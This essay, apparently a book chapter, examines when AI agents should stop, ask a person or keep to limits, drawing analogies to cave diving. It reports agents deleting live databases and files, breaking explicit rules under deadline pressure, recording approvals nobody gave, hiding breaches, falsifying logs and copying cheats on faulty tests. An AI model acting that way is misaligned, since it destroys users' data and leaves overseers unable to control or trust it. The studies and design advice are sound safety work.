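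Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some who reject a plan may prefer another approach, but they must have looked at the plan to reject it. Asking once about a plan may therefore get more attention than asking about each step.

Experienced users also supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the share of turns that users interrupted also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That only works while somebody is watching, so it doesn't help with overnight runs.

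### Reviewers run out of time

Suppose a company has 1,000 runs a day, and each makes five requests that take two minutes each to review. Reviewing them all would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight hours without a break. Each person would review about 240 requests and reach the fiftieth in under two hours. By their fiftieth request, the testers in Anthropic's study were catching about one dangerous command in twenty. Professional reviewers may stay alert for longer, but nobody should assume that they catch 60% of mistakes all day.

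With only three reviewers, the company could answer 720 requests a day, fewer than one per run. The $5 cost would then be misleading, because answering one request would mean leaving another unanswered. The company should raise its threshold until only the 720 most valuable requests a day remain. The threshold would have to be somewhat higher still, because requests arrive in bunches and an agent may hold up other work while it waits.

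A harness can also save reviewers' attention by blocking an action without asking anyone. When Claude Code's automatic check blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person to approve its actions. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own use, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. A wrong block usually means the agent has to try once more, without taking any of a reviewer's time.

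### Do agents ask at the right moments?

In April 2026 agents were poor at asking for information they needed. Trinh's team took 300 software and database tasks that leading models could usually do, and hid three to five gaps in each, such as a missing value or a pair of contradictory instructions. The agents could question another model playing a colleague, which answered only questions about real gaps. With all the information up front, four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks within three tries. When they had to ask for it, they solved 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the software tasks.

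The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%, but it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Telling agents to ask all their questions at the start wouldn't have helped much. When Opus could read the task but not look at the database, it found only 11% of the gaps, and the rest emerged during the work.

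Agents have improved quickly since then. In early December, the ranking for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77, apparently the percentage of tasks solved. Part of the rise may come from changes to the test, because Opus 4.6 now scores 38, up from a combined 24 in the spring. Two thirds of the tasks are also public, so newer models may have trained on some of them. Still, the difference between 38 and 80 is too large to dismiss and suggests the failures in April weren't a permanent limit.

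Those tests concern missing facts, but an agent may also know everything it needs and still lack permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios in two forms. In one, the model saw a proposed action and judged whether to take it, ask first or refuse. In the other, it did the task itself with simulated tools and could ask the user at any point. Every model asked less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of scenarios when judging and 4.2% when acting.

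The drop has no clear explanation because the two forms differed in several ways. For example, the second never mentioned permission and left the model to choose its own action. But the drop does mean that a model's sensible answers about when it would ask are weak evidence of what it will do. A written rule may help. Three of the models chose correctly at least 97% of the time when they had an explicit policy on when to ask.

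Usage data from Claude Code is mildly encouraging. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Nobody checked whether the questions were needed, and Claude itself classified the sessions.

### What should trigger a request?

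An agent that relies on its own confidence to decide when to ask a person may ask too rarely, because agents tend to overestimate their chances of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Suppose such an agent is starting a small job where failure would waste $20, asking costs $5, and a reviewer would catch 60% of failures. The agent would estimate that a review is worth $2.76 and wouldn't ask, but at its actual success rate a review is worth $9.36, which is more than the cost of asking.

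Asking the model to look for bugs in its work gave the most realistic estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents on whether their attempts had succeeded, which made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a constant estimate can be perfectly calibrated. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time and always says "70%", its answer doesn't help anyone choose which runs to review.

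The type of action is easier to check, because the harness receives each command before it runs. Claude Code's automatic check uses only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Its designers removed the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one couldn't lead to a bad decision. In an early test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but treated something the user had said as broader permission than it was. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

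A spending threshold, such as requiring approval for any purchase over $100, is simpler still. The threshold should apply to total spending, or an agent could spend $180 in three $60 purchases without asking. It won't catch actions that cost almost nothing but do great harm, such as deleting a database table.

Disagreement between agents can reveal a mistake that none of them would report alone. If two agents check a migration and each misses one error in five, both will miss the same error one time in 25 if their mistakes are independent. But two copies of the same model may misread the same message in the same way, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* calls a false consensus. If they share every mistake, together they still miss one error in five.

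| Trigger | Can the harness check it without trusting the agent? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | No | Agents overestimate their chances |
| Type of action | Yes, if it inspects what the command does | Whether the user meant to allow it can be unclear |
| Spending | Yes | Harmful actions can be cheap |
| Disagreement | Partly, since it has to trust the other agents | Similar models make the same mistakes |

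The harness should therefore trigger most requests for a person's decision based on the action and how much it would spend. The agent should be able to add a request when it has doubts, but never cancel one because it is confident. Under the divers' convention, any uneasy diver can likewise end a dive, and a confident teammate can't overrule that decision.

### What to hand over, and what to do if nobody answers

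A reviewer who has two minutes needs to know the state of the task, what the agent has changed, the options, and how long is left to decide. Suppose the database migration, with a larger budget this time, has reached a problem at 2 p.m. on Sunday. The handover might read:

- State: all the records should have been copied, but the new database has 3,000 fewer customers than the old one.
- Changes made: the old database has been locked since noon, so customers can't edit their details.
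- Options: find and copy the missing records (about an hour), undo the migration (nine hours), or switch over without them, which would be hard to reverse once new orders arrive.
- Time left: if nobody chooses by 5 p.m., the agent will undo the migration.

The harness can fill in the first two items from its own log. The agent shouldn't be able to edit that log, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records in July. The options depend on the agent's judgement, so the harness should always include stopping as one of them. The agent uses part of the clean-up reserve to write the note.

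The agent also has to ask a question that the person's reply can settle. In Pochampally's tests, agents given a fixed reply of "yes, go ahead" took the action after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, but after only a third of questions about timing. An approve button would therefore fail for many real requests. When Claude Code stopped work, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time and to seek approval 11% of the time.

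If nobody answers, the agent shouldn't take silence as approval. It can carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as looking for the missing customers without changing anything, and the harness can try a second person at 3:30. When Claude Code reaches its limit on blocked actions and has nobody to ask, it ends the run. That may be fine for a coding task where earlier versions are saved, but here it would leave the old database locked on Monday morning. Undoing the migration is safer, but it means deleting the copied records, and destructive actions need a person's approval. So the operator should approve the undo before the run starts.

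## What rule follows from a database deleted in nine seconds?

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. The deletion took one command and nine seconds. As far as anyone has reported, the agent wasn't short of budget or time, and it didn't ask anyone first.

### What happened at PocketOS

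Press accounts of the deletion contradict each other, so a reviewer should start with the accounts from the two companies involved. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the deletion, while the data was still missing. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for the hosting company, Railway, after it had recovered the data. Crane was furious with his suppliers and Railway had a reputation to protect, but their accounts agree on the main events.

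The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the service, it tried to fix mismatched credentials by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It used an API token, a password that lets one program send commands to another, that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. Railway's system carried out the command immediately, without requiring confirmation, and the volume turned out to hold the live database.

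The two accounts differ about the safeguards. Crane complained that nobody could limit a Railway token to particular tasks. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, but Railway hadn't made it obvious which one to pick. Crane also wrote that the backups were on the same volume and were deleted with it, so the newest usable copy was three months old. Railway did keep disaster copies at another site, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, so PocketOS didn't know its data could be recovered. Tom's Hardware later reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full.

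Some press accounts introduced errors. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, which only supplied the model. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key to Amazon's cloud and then searched for the backups. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions such a search. This matters for the review because an agent that searches for backups needs a different remedy from one whose single command happens to delete them along with the database.

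### Coding the case

The four steps that researchers use for deaths in caves also fit this case. The Royal Springs drowning of 1986 is alongside for comparison.

| Step | Royal Springs Cave | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Drowning | Car-rental companies had no recent bookings on a Saturday morning |
| Circumstance | Ran out of gas | No recent copy that PocketOS could restore |
| Harmful action | Got lost | Deleted the live volume |
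| Trigger | Silt, or no guideline | Mismatched credentials, or a token with too much power |

The trigger is again the hardest step to settle. A reviewer who chose the mismatched credentials as the trigger might tell agents to stop and ask whenever a login fails. That rule would have saved PocketOS's database, but logins fail constantly in software development, so nearly all the stops would be unnecessary. Exley made a similar mistake as a teenager when he concluded from one tangle that guidelines were dangerous.

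When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, that is an error of understanding. Explanations like this are weak evidence, especially when the model writes them afterwards for an angry user, but this one fits the known facts. The agent also said it had broken a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted covers commands to Git, the software that stores a project's earlier versions, and doesn't apply to deleting a volume.

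DAN's focus on triggers suits divers who can recognise a trigger in time. The PocketOS agent apparently didn't recognise one, so it would be better to change the circumstances around the deletion. Whatever led the agent to delete the volume, a recent copy that PocketOS could access would have kept the harm small.

### Why the other rules miss

A reserve would not have prevented the deletion, because nothing was running out. The command was only a few lines long, so an agent with 99% of its budget left could still have sent it.

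A turnaround time depends on trouble showing up as delay, which didn't happen here. A time limit would have saved the database only if it had expired just before the command. The abort criterion for repeated failure wouldn't have applied, since the agent had reported only one problem. The criterion for changed conditions comes closer, because it requires an agent to check its assumptions before any step it can't undo. But this agent seems to have thought it was deleting disposable test data.

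Escalation has the same difficulty. An agent won't ask about a step it considers harmless, so something else has to recognise the command as destructive. A harness could hold every command containing the word "delete" and ask a person. In this case, that person would have seen the volume's ID, a string of letters and digits, with no sign that the volume held live bookings. Someone on their fiftieth request of the day would probably have approved the command.

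Crane wants a person to type the volume's name before any deletion. This would help if the name made clear what the volume held. Better still, the harness could look up what depends on the volume and include that in the request, for example "the live booking system is using this disk now".

### A line back to open water

The cave-diving rule that fits best is to run a continuous guideline, which gives divers an unbroken way back from any point. The line doesn't prevent mistakes, but divers can follow it out even if they have no idea what went wrong. The general rule is never to go where there is no secured way back.

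For an agent, it might read:

Before an agent changes live data, someone must have restored a recent backup that is stored where the agent can't reach it. The agent tries each change on a clone first, and its credentials don't allow it to delete data.

The copy has to be in a separate account with separate credentials. PocketOS's ordinary backups were on the volume they were meant to protect. The copy also has to be recent. If the operator makes one every 24 hours, a deletion loses 12 hours of changes on average and 24 at worst. The only copy PocketOS could find was three months old. An operator who also stores a running log of every change somewhere safe can restore the database to the moment before the deletion. For a database, this is the closest equivalent to a cave diver's continuous guideline to the exit.

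The agent shouldn't make this copy itself. In August, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* (Tom's Hardware) described an agent that mistook the user's folder for a temporary backup.

A clone is a working copy where mistakes do no harm, as long as nothing connects it to the original. Another August headline, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, is a warning about running tests next to live files.

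Separate credentials mean that the agent's account can read and edit records but can't delete a volume or a table. When something needs deleting, a person or another program does it from a different account. Railway has since added a safeguard that doesn't need a second account. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but a command sent straight to its system, as the agent's was, took effect at once. Now both have the same delay, during which the customer can cancel. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so with this delay PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion that afternoon.

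An earlier case might have led to that change sooner. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway customer johanstivenrengifo reported that the integrated agent, when asked to look into a connection error, deleted the database and a disk holding about 400 MB of backups. The post apparently predates the PocketOS deletion by some weeks, and the customer marked it as solved without any public reply. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's own agent submits destructive changes for the user's review, which is hard to reconcile with this report unless the safeguard was added later.

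### Would it have stopped the other deletions?

A rule drawn from one case needs testing on others. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, relays a developer's account of losing a personal website's database in July. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it run commands. The agent ran a tool that compares two versions of a database's structure. The tool works in a scratch database, which it wipes first, but the agent gave it the address of the live one. The tool reset all 22 tables, and backups restored only part of the contents.

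The command was called "diff", so a filter looking for the word "delete" would have missed it. The agent could not have reset the live database if its account had lacked permission to remove tables, or if it had been given the address of a clone instead.

In September a developer lost 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), the developer had asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror, a second copy of a project. The existing script couldn't do it, so the agent wrote a new one to clear out the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders, and the script followed them into the live project and emptied it. It also damaged the project's saved history, and the developer had no current copy on another machine. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* notes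 that the developer has since deleted the original post, and nobody has independently confirmed the numbers.

The mirror was itself a kind of clone, and its links to the original made it dangerous. A rehearsal on a clone would have revealed the fault only if that clone had similar links to other disposable files. Taking away the right to delete would have blocked the job, because the agent had to remove the old mirror. It needed permission to delete only inside that folder, enforced by a system that checks where each file really is. Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files a command can touch, but on Windows it requires an added Linux layer. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, other developers mainly criticised the lack of a remote copy, which would have been the easiest remedy.

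TV4, which broadcasts the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, investigated the loss of the show's second season and blamed human error. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4 found no AI involved and that a backup had failed. In October several outlets reported that an AI agent had erased the season weeks before its premiere, including Tom's Hardware in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, traces that story to unnamed sources in the newspaper Aftonbladet. The raw footage survived, and the producers are editing the season again for 2027.

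This case is therefore not an agent failure, but the rule would still have helped, because a secured way to recover data works no matter who deletes it. Someone should also have restored the copy at least once, since a trial restore might have exposed the bad backup while the finished edit still existed.

| Case | A recent copy out of reach | Rehearsal on an isolated clone | No right to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
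| PocketOS, April | Would have undone the damage | Would have stopped it only if the agent had no route to the live volume | Would have stopped it |
| Personal website, July | Would have undone the damage | Would have stopped it if the agent had only the clone's address | Would have stopped it |
| 48,218 files, September | Would have undone the damage | Would have exposed the fault if the clone had similar links | Would have stopped it if the limit followed the links |
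| Television edit, October (no agent) | Would have undone the damage | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the copy works in all four cases, but it helps after the damage is done. The other two parts can prevent the damage, but they depend on details that an operator could easily get wrong.

Four out of four overstates how well a rule about backups works, because these cases made the news for their data loss. The rule would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, for example.

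### What the rule costs on ordinary work

A rule also has to be judged by the safe work it holds up. Suppose a company's agent makes 200 changes a week to a database, and four of them are deletions. These figures are invented:

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves the deletions | 4 a week at $5 | $1,040 |
| Computing time for rehearsals | 200 a week, 10 minutes each, at $0.50 an hour | $867 |
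| Storage for the separate copy | $50 a month | $600 |
| Total | | about $2,500 |

If losing the database would cost the company $100,000, the rule pays for itself if it prevents one such loss every 40 years. This calculation leaves out the engineers' setup time and the delay. Ten minutes per change adds up to 33 hours of waiting a week, which might matter more to the company than the $2,500. The company could skip the rehearsal for changes that are easy to reverse, such as correcting a single address, and keep it for changes that affect a whole table.

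An operator should never skip the copy, because agents have destroyed files during trivial jobs. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* is a November example, involving a task few people would consider risky. The copy is also the part that interferes least, since the agent can work at full speed while it exists. A guideline hinders a diver more, because it takes time to lay and can entangle the diver.

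### An experiment with a second reviewer

Some experimental evidence supports the rehearsal and the separate credentials. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) describes a test, published in November, on live databases under constant traffic. Each database had a main server and a standby server that keeps a running copy. Models acting alone did harm 13 times. The commands were often valid, but some made other users' requests queue or caused the standby to fall behind.

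PostgresAI then tried dividing the work. One model investigates the problem and proposes a change, but can't write to the live database. A fixed program, which isn't an AI model, first tests every step on a clone of the database. A second model reviews the results and can approve the change, reject it or send it back. Only the fixed program can touch the live database, and it applies only approved steps.

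When PostgresAI replayed the models' recorded changes through this system, the system blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the other 378. That is one false stop for 12 harmful changes blocked, a far better ratio than those from mountains and ski slopes.

The result probably overstates how well the system works. PostgresAI describes the replay as retrospective and in-sample, meaning that it used past cases the company had already worked from. The 378 other changes include some that nobody had classified as safe or harmful, so some of the approvals may have been mistakes. Even if the 13 harmful changes were a random sample, there are so few that the true share of harmful changes the system would block could be as low as 64%. The author, Nikolay Samokhvalov, is also chief executive of a company that sells tools for cloning databases.

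The individual failures are more convincing than the total, because some of them show weaknesses in the product. Grok 4.7 deleted indexes, the lookup tables that speed up searches, because they seemed unused on the main server. A second server that customers were reading from depended on them, which checks of the main server alone missed. GLM-5.3, as reviewer, approved a dangerous change because it had run quickly on the clone, where the table was small. A clone has to resemble the original in size and traffic, which makes it more expensive. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the opposite fault and blocked almost everything.

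Better models alone may not solve this. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the highest score when acting alone, yet in all five attempts at one task it violated an unstated ban on restarting the server. Three attempts broke the live main server, and a rehearsal stopped the other two.

### Actions that no copy restores

Even a perfect backup can't undo the disruption caused while the data was missing. PocketOS eventually got its records back, but on the Saturday morning people turned up to collect cars and the rental companies didn't know who they were. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

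Restoring one system can also leave its records inconsistent with those in other systems. After PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, its newest customers no longer had accounts, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix. An agent that has sent messages or moved money has changed systems that its operator can't roll back.

The operator can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. A harness can hold outgoing emails for an hour and payments until the evening, and let a person cancel them. The delay has to be longer than the gap between checks. If an office closes for the weekend and a volume is deleted on Friday afternoon, Railway's 48-hour delay would end on Sunday afternoon, before anyone was back to notice.

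Sending a small batch first limits the damage without requiring anyone to spot the mistake in advance. Suppose an agent is about to email 10,000 customers the wrong price. If it sends 100 emails and waits a day for replies, the company has to send 100 corrections instead of 10,000. An agent can also send payments in small batches, though recovering even a small payment depends on whether the recipient will return it.

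Leaked data is the worst case because nobody can make a stranger forget it. A leak doesn't require an attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents may expose sensitive information while carrying out harmless requests. Smith relays an example from the head of a security company, who has an interest in telling it. Someone asked an agent to create a sample database for testing. The agent logged into a remote server, copied real customer data, including personal information, and put it where the whole team could see it.

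A clone made for rehearsals carries the same risk because it is a second copy of all the customer data. The operator should replace the names, addresses and card numbers with invented ones before giving the agent access.

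## Will an agent keep to a rule, and who should enforce it?

A backup stored out of the agent's reach protects the data even if the agent ignores its instructions, but a turn point or abort criterion works only if the agent stops or something else stops it.

A diver who swims past the turn point may drown. Fear gives divers and expedition leaders a strong reason to decide correctly whether to stop, though not all of them keep to their limits. An agent that oversteps a limit harms the company and its customers but loses nothing itself, so whether it keeps to a rule depends on its training, its instructions and what the harness lets it do.

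### When training makes the rule an obstacle

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score counts only finished tasks, obeying a stop rule lowers it. Suppose 20% of training runs reach the turn point, and 30% of those would succeed if they carried on. A model that ignores the rule then finishes an extra 6% of its tasks. With a reward of 1 for success, the penalty for each breach would have to exceed 0.3 for stopping to score better on average than carrying on. If the program detected only half of the breaches, the penalty would have to exceed 0.6.

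*RLVP* (2026) tested such penalties with simple rules, such as checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request the system has just refused. Models rewarded only for the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every run. With a penalty for each breach, violations almost disappeared and the success rate stayed high. On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold, but the small model in that test finished only about a tenth of the tasks with or without it. That result doesn't show whether the penalty would lower a capable agent's success rate much.

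Agents can learn to break rules even when they could complete a task without doing so. In the tasks built for *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), an agent could succeed within the rules but got a higher reward by breaking them. Training on task reward alone made existing kinds of violation more common and produced new ones.

Impossible tasks make the pressure worse. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI's test had 989 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved before the attack, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. One lesson in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is that persistence is valuable but can also amplify misalignment.

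### Eleven warnings in capital letters

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. He declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change anything, and repeated the instruction many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

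According to SaaStr, the warnings were the only protection because the test and live versions of the app shared a single database, which Lemkin hadn't realised, and Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, which was false. SaaStr calls this lying, but adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may simply have been wrong.

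Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called this unacceptable (Fortune, 2025). He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Within days Replit began giving every app separate databases for development and live use.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. Replit therefore now enforces through permissions what Lemkin had to keep repeating as an instruction. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly. If it deletes a column from the development database, publishing the app deletes that column from the live one too. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, but a user in a hurry could still approve a change that deletes data.

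### How often do models break explicit limits?

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 open models would keep to a rule. It used seven imaginary organisations and 97 scenarios in which the agent could not fully complete its task without breaking a rule. In one, the agent had to release a research grant payment that needed two signatures and had only one. Nobody was available to ask, so the only acceptable result was to stop short and report.

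The researchers stated the rule either in the user's instruction or in an internal document. They ran each task with and without pressure to finish. To apply pressure, they told the agent in the opening message not to stop until the task was done, and the harness sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped.

| Where the rule was | Runs that broke it, no pressure | Runs that broke it, under pressure |
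|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had rarely overlooked the rule. When the rule was in a document and the agent was under pressure, 98.3% of violations came after the text of the rule had reached the agent. In 89% of a sample of these violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. Agents most often broke the rule by using an emergency option whose conditions the situation didn't meet. In the grant task, one model noted that the exception was for payments the bank had returned, and then used it anyway.

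An operator should probably put a stop rule in the instruction rather than in a manual, but two other differences may explain part of the gap between them. The instruction specified which items the rule covered, while agents using the manual had to work that out. And when the text grew too long, the harness summarised it but always kept the opening message intact.

Models differed widely in how often they broke the rule. When the rule was in a document and the agent was under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models, so the strongest commercial agents could fall anywhere in that range.

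Half of the extra violations under pressure happened before the harness had sent any reminders, so the opening instructions to finish were enough to cause them. The harness used in this test includes some of those instructions by default, so an operator could be putting a stop rule next to an instruction never to stop. Changing that instruction to "finish the task, or stop and report why you can't" would be an easy remedy to test.

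Operators also can't rely on agents to report their own breaches. Each of the six models that broke the most rules disclosed the violation in at most 9 of its 19 or 20 sampled runs. One model recorded a finance chief's approval that nobody had given, then submitted a regulatory return. The harness should therefore count breaches from its own log.

### The wording of the rule

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked 12 models to recommend a supplier for an office purchase. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. When the prompt said that state regulation required certified suppliers but mentioned no penalty, ten of the models complied every time.

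Compliance fell in several models when they were also told that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400. The sharpest drop was in Gemini 3 Flash, from 100% to 34%. A larger fine that was likely to be imposed brought compliance back to 100%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. An operator should therefore write "start cleaning up at 191 dollars" and leave out what an overrun would cost.

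Urgency had the largest effect. In one version of the test, where the prompt mentioned a small fine and an employee said there was a deadline, compliance was 9% or lower in every model. The result is less alarming because the model was told that a regulation existed but not told to follow it. But when the researchers added an instruction to obey all laws whatever the user asked, only Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to full compliance.

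These models were recommending a supplier in a chat, and newer models have since replaced several of them. The deadline result still matters for long tasks because many have real deadlines. For example, the migration agent is working to a deadline because the company needs its database on Monday morning.

### Does rule-breaking spread?

Among people, breaking a rule can gradually become normal practice. A diver skips a check, nothing goes wrong, and a teammate who noticed skips it too. After enough uneventful dives, the team may no longer consider the check necessary. Safety researchers call this the normalisation of deviance.

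Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, looked for something similar in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, so correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit the test and to report a task they couldn't complete. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

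Agents in teams could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents who saw a record that included a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat was often enough for cheating to spread, without a long run of breaches that passed without incident.

Some agents also cheated without seeing an example. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams that had an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 did. An operator who tells agents exactly which check ends the task may lead them to satisfy the check instead of doing the work.

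Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats copied them. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, but that any cheat in the record, even a rejected one, also shows them a method that works. It may therefore be safer for the harness to remove rejected work from the shared record than to mark it as rejected, though these experiments did not test this.

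A warning from an honest agent worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. Once the system had accepted it, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

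Whether an agent keeps to a rule also depends on the model. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. In 84 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat that had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time, though its true rate of cheating could still be as high as 3.5%. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so Claude's better result here may not hold elsewhere.

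A team of agents is easier to reset than a team of people, because an operator can start the next job with new agents and a clean record, while an expedition leader has to work with people who remember last season. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time when they continued in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had involved no cheat.

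### Prompt, training or harness?

A developer or operator can put a rule in three places:

| Place | What it can express | How it fails | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Almost anything a person can write, including exceptions | The model weighs the rule against the task, or the harness cuts it when the text gets too long | Minutes to write, but the model rereads it at every step. A 200-token rule adds 100,000 tokens over 500 steps. |
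| Training | Habits and judgement that are hard to write down | Breaches become rarer without becoming impossible, and may return in unfamiliar situations | Many practice tasks with a way to detect breaches. A company that rents a model usually can't do this itself. |
| Harness | Anything software can count or check before an action | It misses dangers its checks don't cover, and stops good runs that match them | Engineering time, a short delay for each check, and false stops |

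A formula in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) illustrates the difference between a trained habit and a ban. Suppose an agent learns from feedback in a situation where people never approve of a certain action. After *n* such experiences, its chance of taking the action is

*α*/(*α* + *β* + *n*),

where *α* and *β* describe its starting tendency. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 9, the chance starts at 10%. It falls to 1% after 90 experiences and 0.1% after 990, but never reaches zero. At 0.1%, a company whose agents meet the situation 1,000 times a day should expect about one breach a day. A ban in the harness allows none, provided it covers every route to the action. But a ban can't learn that it was wrong.

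Spending limits belong in the harness because it already has the exact amount spent, while models tend to underestimate how much more they will need. Permissions belong there too, because an agent without a credential for deleting data can't use one, even under a deadline or after seeing a teammate do so.

"Stop if conditions have changed" is much harder to put into software. Suppose the migration plan assumes few customers will order on Sunday, but the sales team announces a one-day discount that morning. A harness could monitor orders if somebody had thought to include that check, but nobody can list every change in advance. A model might read the announcement and recognise what it means for the plan.

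The harness can still control when that judgement happens, by blocking each irreversible step until someone has rechecked the plan's assumptions. A different model or a person should do this check, because the agents in Lee's test often wrote down the correct rule and then broke it.

### Rules that a harness can read

Programmers can write such checks in ordinary code, but researchers have also designed shorter languages for them. One of the earliest for AI agents came from Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check, and what to do if the condition is true. The migration's turn point might look like this:

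```
rule @turn_point
trigger copy_batch
check spending_over(191)
enforce invoke_action(start_clean_up)
end
```

Before every batch, the harness would check the spending so far and start the clean-up if it had passed 191 dollars. A programmer still has to write the short function behind "spending_over". A rule can also make the harness end the run, ask a person, or tell the model to re-examine its plan, so the same language can combine fixed limits with judgement.

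Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. Their rules caught over 90% of the risky programs that a coding agent tried to run. In a simulated household, they prevented every dangerous action in ten categories, such as pouring water on a laptop. A self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. Checking the conditions took less than three milliseconds on average, while the runs lasted about 10 to 25 seconds.

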